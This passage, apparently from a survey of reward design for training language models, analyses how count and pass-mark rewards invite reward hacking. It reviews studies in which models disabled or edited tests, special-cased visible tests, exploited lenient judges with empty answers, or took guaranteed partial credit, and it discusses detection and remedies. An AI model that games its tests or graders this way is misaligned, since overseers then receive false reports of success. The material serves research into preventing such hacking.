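Yang and colleagues fixed the denominator for two reasons. If they had divided by the highest count in each batch, the second model would have had to predict a target whose scale changed from step to step. One extreme attempt could also have changed every other reward in its batch. For example, an attempt that passes seven checks would earn 0.35 if the best attempt in the batch passed 20, but 0.20 if the best passed 35. With the denominator fixed at 20, it always earns 0.35.

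### More checks and more turns

A reward per check can prolong an agent's attempts. When the agent can't complete a task, the count still adds 0.05 for each further check it passes, while an all-or-nothing reward adds nothing. Turns carry no penalty, so trying something else raises the expected reward as long as it is more likely to pass another check than to break one. Rewarding the share of checks passed has the same effect within a single task. The count also gives more weight to tasks with many checks, which tend to need long attempts.

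Yang and colleagues saw the number of turns per attempt grow uncontrollably in experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model. They tried several changes to the reward, including a length penalty, but attempts still grew past 50 turns with that penalty.

For the 122-billion-parameter model, they used the plain count with no length penalty and monitored turns and tokens. Turns per attempt rose from 10.4 to about 21, and tokens from 11,500 to about 18,000. Both levelled off after about 60 training steps. The average reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.345 in the first 50 steps and then stayed near that level.

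Yang and colleagues argue that the agent was not just prolonging its attempts, because they stopped getting longer and the agent got better at the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1. This is plausible, but the training system may have helped to stop the growth in length. To save time, it launches more attempts than it needs, keeps the first 512 to finish and cancels the rest. In one step it cancelled 48 of 561. Very long attempts were therefore less likely to influence the model or count towards the averages.

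The agent took many more turns on the benchmark than it had in training.

| | Original model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 43.8% | 49.4% | 64.0% |
| Medium tasks solved | 56% | 58% | 78% |
| Hard tasks solved | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Average turns | 41.1 | 31.5 | 94.4 |

Reinforcement learning tripled the number of turns and raised the score by 20 points on medium tasks but only three on hard ones. On six of the tasks it failed, the agent took between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 6 to 40 turns on the same tasks, though it had a larger input window and could reason before acting. The agent seems to have learned to persist but not to recognise when persisting was useless, as one would expect from a reward that does not penalise extra turns.

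The number of turns can also rise for reasons unrelated to the reward. In another of Tencent's runs, 98.3% of attempts to summarise the agent's full history failed, so the agent lost its record of what it had done and repeated it, and average turns rose from 22 to 30. A length penalty would have discouraged the repeated work without restoring the agent's memory.

The reward formula may also give the agent an incentive to make the report on individual checks unreadable. If the grader can't read this report, it gives 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, so that a completed task always earns something. But a completed task with four checks earns only 0.2 if the report is readable, a fifth as much. The agent controls the environment where the checks run, and Yang and colleagues had no way to detect tampering during a run. They did record why each unreadable report had failed, which would help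 them notice an agent that had learned to cause such failures.

Their main defence was to remove exploitable tasks before training. They had another language model reject tasks with leaked tests, shortcuts to the solution, requirements missing from the instructions, or checks too weak to show that the agent had met the goal.

It isn't clear how much the reward contributed to T1's results. An earlier run with an all-or-nothing reward improved the original model only from 43.8% to 47.2%, but that run also used different tasks, a different starting model and a less stable training method. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they never compared the rewards with everything else equal.

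### When a model can change the tests

Agents that work with files can sometimes alter the tests themselves. Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, which appeared earlier in connection with rare exploits, measure this precisely. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the file that states the puzzle and the file that checks the answer. Two rewards score each response:

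$$R_{\text{proxy}} = 1 \text{ if the tests pass, otherwise } 0$$

$$R_{\text{true}} = 1 \text{ if the answer solves the original puzzle, otherwise } 0$$

Training uses the proxy reward, plus a basic reward for format. Khalifa and colleagues count a response as a hack when its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. This measure doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, because anyone can check the arithmetic exactly.

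The examples used for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues followed the common practice of keeping every example that passed the tests. This filter removed honest failures but kept examples that passed by cheating. These are the cheating examples mentioned earlier, about 1.2% of the total.

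After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to over 96% in the final evaluation for both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%.

The growth follows from the reward. Suppose a share $h$ of responses are hacks that always pass, and honest attempts succeed with probability $q$. The average reward is $h + (1-h)q$, so the average advantages, before any division by the standard deviation, are

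$$A_{\text{hack}} = (1-h)(1-q) \qquad A_{\text{honest}} = -h\,(1-q)$$

If honest attempts sometimes fail, a hack has a positive advantage, and honest attempts have a negative average advantage as soon as any hacks appear. If 1% of responses are hacks and honest attempts succeed half the time, a hack's average advantage is about +0.5 and an honest attempt's is about −0.005. The pressure against honest attempts is tiny at first but grows with the share of hacks, $h$. This fits the results of Khalifa and colleagues, who observed that some models stopped improving at the puzzles and switched to hacking, while others abandoned correct methods they had already learned.

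A larger share of hacks in the examples made models hack earlier and, in some cases, more often. Qwen2.5-3B's hack rate levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples were hacks, but reached about 45% to 52% when 10% or 20% were. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B had reached about 60% after reinforcement learning alone, so if this was the same version, the mostly honest examples may have reduced hacking. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share affected only how soon the hack rate reached about 80%.

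The fine-tuning also affected the type of hack. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been trained on examples of cheating, almost always disabled the check, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had not, changed the puzzle to fit an answer it could reach.

The behavior carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, where the models could see up to three tests but couldn't edit any. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs that passed the visible tests, the share that special-cased those tests or used similar shortcuts rose from 4% to 41%. Another language model identified these programs, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

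The most effective remedy was to remove the hacks from the examples before fine-tuning. Hacking by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy. Someone has to verify the examples properly, but only once. This model didn't discover the hack by itself, so the remedy might do less for one that does, such as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Penalties during training also helped (see "Remedies that apply to any count or threshold").

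### What a model learns before it hacks

A model's behaviour may look honest for many training steps while it learns how the tests differ from the real task. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tried to measure this learning in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained several models with GRPO on 3,200 programming problems and ran most of their detailed experiments on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct.

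The training reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known weaknesses, any of which could let a program pass without solving the problem. A complete suite gave the true score. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete suite and below 0.1 on the complete one. By the end of training, the average score on the incomplete suite was 0.86, while the true score had fallen to 0.12 from a peak of 0.49 near step 100. Rewarding the share of tests passed therefore didn't prevent hacking, and neither did the all-or-nothing reward used by Khalifa and colleagues.

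At regular intervals, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved its problem, whether it would pass the tests, and how it might exploit a gap between the two. Two other language models scored the replies. The table shows when each ability passed the researchers' threshold.

| What the model could do | Step |
|---|---|
| Judge whether a program was correct | 27 |
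| Predict whether the tests would accept it | 47 |
| Explain how it exploited the tests | 103 |
| Hack at least a quarter of the time | 164 |

The first ability isn't a warning sign by itself, since a model that is learning to program should get better at judging programs. The exact steps also depend on the threshold. The combined measure, which is the share of known hacks for which the model showed all three abilities, is more informative. It passed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

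This measure also gave information about later hacking that the current hack rate did not. Among checkpoints (saved versions of the model) that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with a high combined score reached an average hack rate of 37% within 20 steps. Those that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score reached only 25%. A developer who looked only at the current hack rate would have expected the second group to hack more. The measure requires a collection of known hacks, though, and developers often don't know their tests' weaknesses.

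Beigi and colleagues then changed the reward after about 180 steps, when the model was hacking about 40% of the time. When they repaired two of the three weaknesses, the model moved to the third, and its use of that hack reached 49% to 61% within 60 steps. When they switched to the complete test suite, the hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the combined score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and the hack rate reached 25% again in only 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

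A correct reward had therefore stopped the hacking without removing the model's ability to do it. This matters if developers later train the same model on other flawed tests. However, the experiment restored the same weaknesses, so it doesn't show how quickly the model would exploit new ones.

The model's written reasoning left out about a third of the understanding of exploits that it showed when questioned directly. At step 40, the model's reasoning described 82% of a fixed set of hacked programs as correct. By step 200, it described 14% as correct, and the model acknowledged that 74% were wrong.

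The combined score also rose with the rate of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. Both increased during training, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that one led to the other, although the score began to rise about 45 steps earlier. Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no such misalignment in larger models that had learned to hack, so the connection may depend on the model or the training.

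### Models that barely learned to hack

As mentioned earlier, EleutherAI had trouble training models to exploit flawed tests, so the previous two studies' results may not hold for every model, even with long training. It built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed test program, and a secure test program for comparison. Some exploits required only a particular comment in the code, while others were hard even for strong open models. The problem descriptions contained disguised hints, so a model could in principle work out each exploit.

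EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations, including several attempts per problem with feedback. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless prompted to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure rewards grew one-fifth as fast as the reward. Even that gap overstates the hacking, because many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that weak tests missed.

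EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13 types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen used them in under 5%. The two models were about equally able to hack, but only GPT-OSS developed a general tendency to do it.

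The model family can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-8B hacked almost constantly after Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned it and then trained it with reinforcement learning. The variety of exploits probably matters too. In the arithmetic puzzles, one trick works on every problem, so each success makes the same behaviour more likely on the next. Beigi and colleagues' three weaknesses also applied throughout their training problems. With 26 types spread over 750 problems, each trick would apply to only about 29 problems on average, and the model would have to discover most of the other tricks separately. A model that generalises from one exploit to the next, as GPT-OSS seems to, would be less limited by this variety.

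Real training sets probably lie between these extremes. Many coding tasks share testing software, so a weakness in that software could affect thousands of tasks, while a mistake in an individual test would affect only one. The results suggest that developers should fix the shared weaknesses first.

### Correct labels without explanations

A pass mark can also apply to a single answer. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models at Meta to decide whether posts and accounts violated a policy. Each model reasoned in writing and then gave a true or false answer. When the reward depended only on whether this answer was correct, the reasoning shrank from roughly 250 words to under 50, and some explanations became nearly empty.

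Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it could also be efficiency. The reward measured the label correctly, and the model earned it by giving correct labels. If 50 words lead to the same decision as 250, the shorter response takes less compute. The reward didn't directly favor short explanations, though. Perhaps longer reasoning more often led the model to change a correct decision, but the paper doesn't test this.

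The argument for calling this hacking depends on what the explanations were for. Liu and colleagues wanted the model to apply the policy step by step and give reasons grounded in it, and a bare label doesn't do that. This counts as hacking under the loose definition used here, but under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition it would count only if the model had become worse at the whole task, including the explanations.

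The shorter responses also made the rate of factual errors misleading. It fell during training, but mostly because the model made fewer factual statements. Models that had supervised fine-tuning first kept a well-organised style of reasoning, but they made more factual errors and often wrote plausible explanations to fit the label. A long explanation therefore doesn't prove that the model reached its decision by reasoning.

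To restore the reasoning, Liu and colleagues used the average of four rewards:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(R_{\text{label}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{rubric}}\right)$$

The length reward encourages responses within a target range. The rubric reward comes from a language model or human annotations and measures whether the reasoning follows the instructions and applies the policy correctly. The next table gives F1 scores on one moderation task, with the paper's confidence intervals.

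| Reward | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Label and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| Label, format and length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| All four | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

For Qwen 3 8B, the length reward alone didn't improve the labels, so any extra text the model wrote didn't help. Adding the rubric raised the score by 12 points. This suggests that better reasoning can lead to better decisions, and that the collapse into short answers had removed some useful reasoning. The evidence is modest, because the intervals overlap and the rubric also gives the model extra information about the policy, which might have helped even with short explanations.

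Equal weights also make the label no more important than format or length. A response with the wrong label can earn up to 0.75 if it does well on the other three rewards, as much as a response with the correct label, format and length but useless reasoning. A careful judge would probably lower the rubric score for a wrong conclusion, but the model could still gain from persuasive reasoning that the judge fails to question.

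Other training choices may have mattered more than the reward. In an experiment on selecting training examples, Liu and colleagues reported an F1 score of 0.87 for Qwen 3 8B on the same task. They also found that increasing the responses per update from 128 to 1,024 raised another performance measure on this task from 0.18 to 0.81.

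## Why a jump in the reward invites exploitation

The same model can pad its answers under one reward and special-case the tests under another. Much of the difference comes from how much each reward increases for one more good item, and where it doesn't increase at all.

### What one more item earns

The table uses the notation from the start, with $n$ items counted, or $g$ good items among $N$ in all.

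| Reward | Gain from one more good item | Easy ways to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Count, $w\,n$ | $w$, without end | Add items of any kind |
| Ratio, $g/N$ | $\dfrac{N-g}{N(N+1)}$ | Add easy items or attempt fewer |
| Threshold at $m$ | 0, except for the item that reaches $m$ | Find anything that crosses the mark |
| Count capped at $c$ | $w$ up to $c$, then 0 | Pad up to the cap |

If eight of ten items are good, adding a good one raises the fraction of good items by 0.018, and removing a bad one raises it by 0.089, about five times as much. But to remove a bad item, the model has to identify one. If it can't, it can still add easy items, as the models trained on factual precision did.

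Under a threshold, a model gains from whatever gets it across the mark, even if the work is no better.

### Honest progress against a trick

A short derivation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an answer has quality $q$, measured in points, and the grader's measurement adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The answer passes if the measurement reaches the mark $c$. Its expected reward is then

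$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \Phi(q - c)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The table compares one point of honest improvement with a trick that adds three points to the measurement without improving the work.

| Starting quality | Gain from one honest point | Gain from the trick | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points short | 0.021 | 0.499 | 23 |
| 2 points short | 0.136 | 0.819 | 6.0 |
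| 1 point short | 0.341 | 0.819 | 2.4 |
| At the mark | 0.341 | 0.499 | 1.5 |
| 1 point above | 0.136 | 0.159 | 1.2 |

Under a linear reward, the ratio would be 3 in every row. The threshold reward therefore favours the trick more than a linear reward does when the model starts more than about 1.3 points below the threshold, and less when it starts closer to the threshold or above it. By this reasoning, a jump in the reward encourages exploitation mainly in models that score below the threshold.

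Gaining three points honestly would earn the same reward as the trick, 0.499, so the argument depends on the trick being easier to find. Honest improvement usually comes in small steps, and the first of the three points earns only 0.021, so training barely reinforces it. A trick such as disabling a test can gain all three points at once. A trick that needs several separate discoveries, each useless alone, would get just as little reinforcement along the way as honest work.

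The trick's advantage also depends on the amount of noise. With a standard deviation of 3, one point of honest improvement from three points below the mark raises the expected reward by 0.094, while the trick raises it by 0.341, a ratio of only 3.6. With no noise, honest progress earns nothing until it reaches the mark.

Experiments have not isolated this effect. The coding studies with all-or-nothing rewards differ from those with partial credit in too many other ways to compare the two reward shapes.

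### Groups without signal

The flat stretch below the mark causes a second problem in GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group. If each of $K$ rollouts passes with probability $p$, the probability that all of them fail is

$$(1-p)^K$$

*I-SDPO* (2026) uses this formula to show how quickly the problem shrinks as a model improves. With 16 rollouts, 18.5% of groups fail completely at a success rate of 10%, and 2.8% at a success rate of 20%. With eight rollouts and an honest success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups fail completely ($0.99^8$), so only about one group in 13 contains a success to learn from.

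Suppose the model also writes a shortcut in 5% of its rollouts and the grader always accepts it. About 39% of groups contain a success, and five out of six successes are shortcuts. The model learns mostly from shortcuts just because they succeed more often, and their share grows as training reinforces them.

Groups in which every rollout passes also have no differences to learn from. The share of groups with signal is therefore

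$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

With eight rollouts, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is at least 83.2% when the success rate is between 20% and 80%, the range that *DRIFT* (2026) treats as medium difficulty. When the success rate is below about 8%, most groups have no signal. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that this also happens in practice, with 85% of groups giving no gradient at the worst point of training.

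*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct rollout and a model's relative performance. The correlation doesn't show how much the missing signal hurts performance, because a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

A group without signal can still change the model if the training objective has other parts. Many objectives include a penalty, called the KL term, for moving away from the starting model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. On these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update.

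A second reward can also take over. Let every rollout in a group get the same main reward $V$, and let a second reward $h_i$ with weight $w$ vary between them. After division by the standard deviation, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{w h_i - w\bar{h}}{w\, s_h} = \frac{h_i - \bar{h}}{s_h}$$

where $\bar{h}$ and $s_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of the second reward. The weight cancels, so a term that makes up 1% of the reward has the same effect as one that makes up half of it. This explains why Prime Intellect's planted word could spread fastest when every response got the same score on the visible task.

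Developers have several ways to avoid wasted groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists resampling, as in *DAPO*; computing advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token; and adjusting task weights during training, which improved results on the weakest tasks. Resampling replaces groups without signal, but it doesn't distinguish honest successes from shortcuts. In the example above, it would fill each batch with groups whose successes are mostly shortcuts, and each update would include about two and a half times as many of these groups.

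### Which shortcut a model finds first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether developers can predict before training which exploit a model will find first. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and the only reward came from a second language model that judged whether each answer matched the reference. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:".

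Before each run, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the model produced each of 14 such patterns and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied the two rates together, then by the 256 responses in each training step, to get the pattern's exposure. For example, a pattern that the model writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about six rewarded responses per step.

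Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest judge acceptance rate in only six of these runs, and in five it ranked highest on neither factor. Higher exposure also led to earlier exploitation, with the delay roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

Exposure predicts the first exploit better than later ones. Once one pattern makes up most of each group, a second can gain on it only if the model still produces the second pattern and the judge accepts it more often than the first. In several runs, a second pattern emerged this way.

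The unmodified model wrote these patterns in only 19 of its 174,760 responses, and runs without planted examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns to the supervised fine-tuning examples. Their results apply to a model that already produces the shortcut occasionally before reinforcement learning starts, as in the calculation of groups without signal.

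### Why hard tasks favour shortcuts

All the exploitation in these runs occurred on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Lyu and colleagues made 12 pairs of runs with the same judge and starting model, one on hard problems and one on easy ones. In seven pairs, the model exploited a pattern only on the hard problems, and the reverse never happened.

The size of the advantage explains part of this. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of a group of eight, each accepted response gets the advantage

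$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-a)}{8a}}$$

In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, a ratio of about 2.6.

A pattern also has to do better than the average response. A pattern that the judge accepts half the time gains on hard problems, where ordinary answers succeed about a fifth of the time, but loses on easy problems, where they succeed almost two thirds of the time. This second effect is a derivation, but it fits the data, since a score that accounted for it separated exploited patterns from the others slightly better than exposure did.

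The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. The study also covers only one small model and patterns that researchers already knew about.

Evidence from finished models points in the same direction:

- Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles in which they had to find a rule that explains why some trains go east. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name, which satisfied the checker without stating a rule. Across all models, this happened 40 times in the ten easier levels and 458 times in the ten harder ones.
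- *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted exploits in Wordle and two other puzzle games. Most of the five models tested hacked more as the games became harder.
- *BAITBENCH* found less hacking on machine-learning tasks with larger datasets, perhaps because honest methods work better with more data.

A harder task can also make a hack harder to carry out. Khalifa and colleagues found that their trained models took shortcuts less often on a harder set of LeetCode problems than on HumanEval, and they suggest that hacks are harder there. The highest rate on LeetCode was 14% of the programs that passed the visible tests. The effect of difficulty on hacking depends on how much harder the task is than the trick. In the derivation, a harder task increases the distance to the mark, but the trick may then cover less of that distance.

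### Grader errors near the mark

A grading error of a given size changes a linear reward by the same amount at any score. It changes a threshold reward only if it moves the score across the threshold, and then the answer gains or loses the whole reward. Under the noise assumed above, the grader gives the wrong result 0.1% of the time for an answer three points from the threshold, 16% of the time for one a point away, and half the time for one at the threshold.

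A threshold also adds little reward for moving answers far from the region where errors are common. Going from two points above the threshold to three raises the chance of passing by only about two percentage points.

Grading errors do more damage when honest successes are rare. Suppose the grader accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 98% of rewarded answers are correct. If it is right 1% of the time, only about a third are.

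Whether the model learns a hack from these errors depends on how consistent they are. Random errors reinforce many unrelated wrong answers, and their effects should partly cancel. If the grader keeps accepting the same bad pattern, every error reinforces the same behaviour.

A grader's average accuracy can therefore be misleading. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge that was 97.9% accurate on a standard test with the model it was built from, which was 93.3% accurate. The more accurate judge accepted a lone "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, while the less accurate one accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, the trained model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one.

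In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe graders as compressing many qualities into a single score. A pass mark is an extreme case because it leaves only two possible scores.

Even when every answer is graded correctly, a pass-or-fail reward gives a lucky solution the same credit as a reliable one. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) took correct solutions to mathematics problems, kept the first 90% of the reasoning and had the model finish them again. For short solutions to hard problems, as few as 74% of the new endings led to a correct answer, yet a pass-or-fail reward would have given the original solutions full credit. Some failed solutions also contained reasoning that could have led to the right answer.

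### Human bonuses and tax notches

In *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, Healy (1985) studied similar incentives among executives whose bonuses began at a minimum level of profit and sometimes stopped growing at a maximum. When profit was too low to earn a bonus, or already above the maximum, executives tended to make accounting choices that moved reported profit into later years. Between the two limits, they tended to make choices that raised the current year's reported profit.

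Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found that firms tended to sell more at the end of their fiscal year and less at the beginning of the next, as one would expect if salespeople move sales between years to meet annual targets. A language model can't save the surplus from one rollout for another, so this gaming has no direct counterpart in the training runs considered here.

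A tax notch is a jump in the total tax owed when income crosses a threshold. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, studied notches in Pakistan's income tax. Reported incomes clustered just below the thresholds, but most taxpayers who would have been better off reporting less did not do so. Some models likewise never learn a hack that would raise their reward, though for a different reason. Unlike taxpayers, who can read the rules, a model usually has to produce a hack by chance before it can learn it.

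### The case for caps and pass marks

A cap solves the main problem with a count, because the reward stops encouraging the model to add more once every rollout reaches the cap. But the designers have to know how much is enough. On a question that needs ten facts, FactAlign's cap of 100 supported facts still leaves room for 90 filler claims. If the cap is too low, the reward doesn't encourage the model to include useful material beyond it.

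An all-or-nothing reward can also be harder to game than a finer score. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* argues that such a reward for factual answers resists hacking because it gives no partial credit for changes in style. The paper reports training Qwen3-8B with this reward and with a VeriScore reward based on the share of supported claims.

| | All-or-nothing reward | VeriScore reward |
|---|---|---|
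| Incorrect claims in long answers | 45.8% | 51.7% |
| Change in score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness | −1.4% | −22.8% |

The pass mark did better on these figures, but the two graders also checked for different things. The all-or-nothing grader checked the whole answer for contradictions with a set of documents, while VeriScore checked whether each claim had support. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the jump itself.

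All-or-nothing grading also penalizes long answers. If each claim is independently correct 95% of the time, an answer with ten claims passes 60% of the time and one with thirty passes 21%. This should push the model toward shorter answers, but the paper reports that the model kept nearly the same number of correct claims. The KL term, which held the model close to its starting point, may be part of the reason.

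The strongest evidence that an accurate pass mark can be safe comes from the train puzzles. Helff and colleagues trained two identical models, changing only the checker. The first checker tested whether the model's answer labeled each train correctly. The second did the same after renaming the trains, so an answer that listed trains by name failed but a genuine rule still passed. The gap between apparent and genuine success grew during training with the first checker but stayed near zero with the second. Both rewards depended on passing a check, so correcting the check was enough to remove this hack. The result covers one kind of logic puzzle, and few tasks allow such an exact test.

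### Partial credit as a sure payment

The usual way to soften a jump is to give partial credit, but a model can then collect reward without finishing the task. In the derivation above, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 3 smooths the curve and cuts the trick's lead over an honest point from 23 times to 3.6 times, but it also raises the expected reward for an answer three points short from 0.001 to 0.159. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards, since each added term is something else to exploit.

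Suppose a model can earn a sure payment $b$ without solving the problem, while an honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and earns $r$ if it does. If failed attempts earn nothing, the sure payment is better whenever

$$b > p\,r$$

The Lua model in *Agnostics*, which printed "0" to collect its partial reward, had a similar incentive.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested this rule in *Honesty Is a Race*. In one task, a model judged whether a Python function was correct. If it answered "buggy", it had to supply an input that exposed the bug, and a program checked that input. If it answered "correct", it got the reward $b$ without a check, even when the function had a bug. Their other tasks involved logical deduction and school mathematics problems on which the model could earn $b$ by saying it didn't know.

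Across seven combinations of model and task, most runs with $pr/b$ well below 1 ended with the model choosing the guaranteed reward nearly every time, and no run with $pr/b$ above 1 did. Some runs with $pr/b$ slightly below 1 recovered because the model's success rate rose before it stopped attempting the task.

To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random. The lottery had the same expected reward at the start but did not reward improvement. On one logic task with $pr/b$ at 0.95, all four runs with the lottery collapsed, while all four with the checker recovered and were honest on 68% to 85% of the relevant problems.

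A larger reward for the honest answer isn't always better. When $pr/b$ was 3, the two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov had more success when they started with a larger reward and reduced it after the model's success rate had risen. On a harder logic task, this schedule kept the model at least 67% honest in three runs, while using the smaller reward from the start left it at most 47% honest.

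The rule suggests that partial credit is worth using when the model must do real work to earn it and the easily collected part is smaller than the expected reward for an honest attempt. The checks in Tencent's terminal tasks came closer to meeting these conditions than the reward for printing any output, because each check was meant to represent a similar amount of work. A smooth score doesn't guarantee safety, though. Verma reports that a search agent trained on F1 alone collapsed, while one trained on several rewards did not.

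A pass mark is better when the check is accurate on the answers that training will produce, and when the model already passes often enough for most groups to contain both successes and failures. With eight rollouts per group, a success rate between 20% and 80% is enough. If the model almost never passes, it has little to learn from even when the check is accurate, and if the check has a flaw, most of the successes may come from exploiting it.

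## Remedies that apply to any count or threshold

Some remedies, such as relevance terms for facts, the minimum score for reasoning steps and repetition penalties for length, suit only one kind of count. Others apply to almost any reward, because they change how bonuses add up, how much weight extreme scores get, how far the model may drift or which responses it learns from.

### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

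In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described a program learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the reward each time it headed towards the goal.

Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrates the problem with an agent moving along a row of positions. Each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If designers add 3 for every move towards the goal, one step forward and one step back earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats these two steps for long enough earns more than one that reaches the goal.

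Ng, Harada and Russell published a remedy in 1999, potential-based shaping. The designers give every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, an estimate of how promising it is, and add only the change in potential to the reward:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If each position's potential is 3 higher than the last, a step forward earns −1 + 3 and a step back earns −1 − 3. The pair now costs 2, exactly as it did without any bonus. Over a whole episode of $T$ steps, the middle terms cancel:

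$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The *Delta* method for reasoning steps relies on the same cancellation. No cycle of states can yield a net gain from the shaping, as Wiewiora (2003) notes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, under standard conditions, the best policy with the added reward is also the best policy without it.

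### What the guarantee requires in text generation

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The potential might be a grader's estimate of how close a proof is to completion. If the model reaches 0.7, falls to 0.3 by deleting a lemma, and then restores the lemma, it loses 0.4 and gets 0.4 back.

The guarantee has conditions that text generation can easily break:

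- Every finished response must have a potential of zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this condition for episodes of limited length.
- The shaping and the main reward must use the same discount factor, as *Length Value Model* (2026) points out. That paper proposes a model that estimates length token by token as a potential.
- The potential shouldn't depend on the policy. It may change over time if the changes have the right structure, but *Length Value Model* recommends a fixed one, because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly when developers update the potential along with the policy.

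If the potential is zero at the end of a response, the undiscounted shaping rewards for any response to a prompt add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. This sum is the same for every rollout in a GRPO group, so subtracting the group's average removes it. GRPO's usual form also gives every token in a response the same advantage, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives, so correctly designed shaping has no effect on it. Shaping can still help an algorithm that credits tokens separately, such as PPO.

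When the final potential isn't zero, shaping affects GRPO by acting as a second reward for the finished response. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a reasoning score as the potential, and its shaping rewards add up to the score of the complete response. The paper presents a theorem that this leaves the best policy unchanged. The theorem is hard to reconcile with the condition that the final potential be zero, since two finished responses can have different scores.

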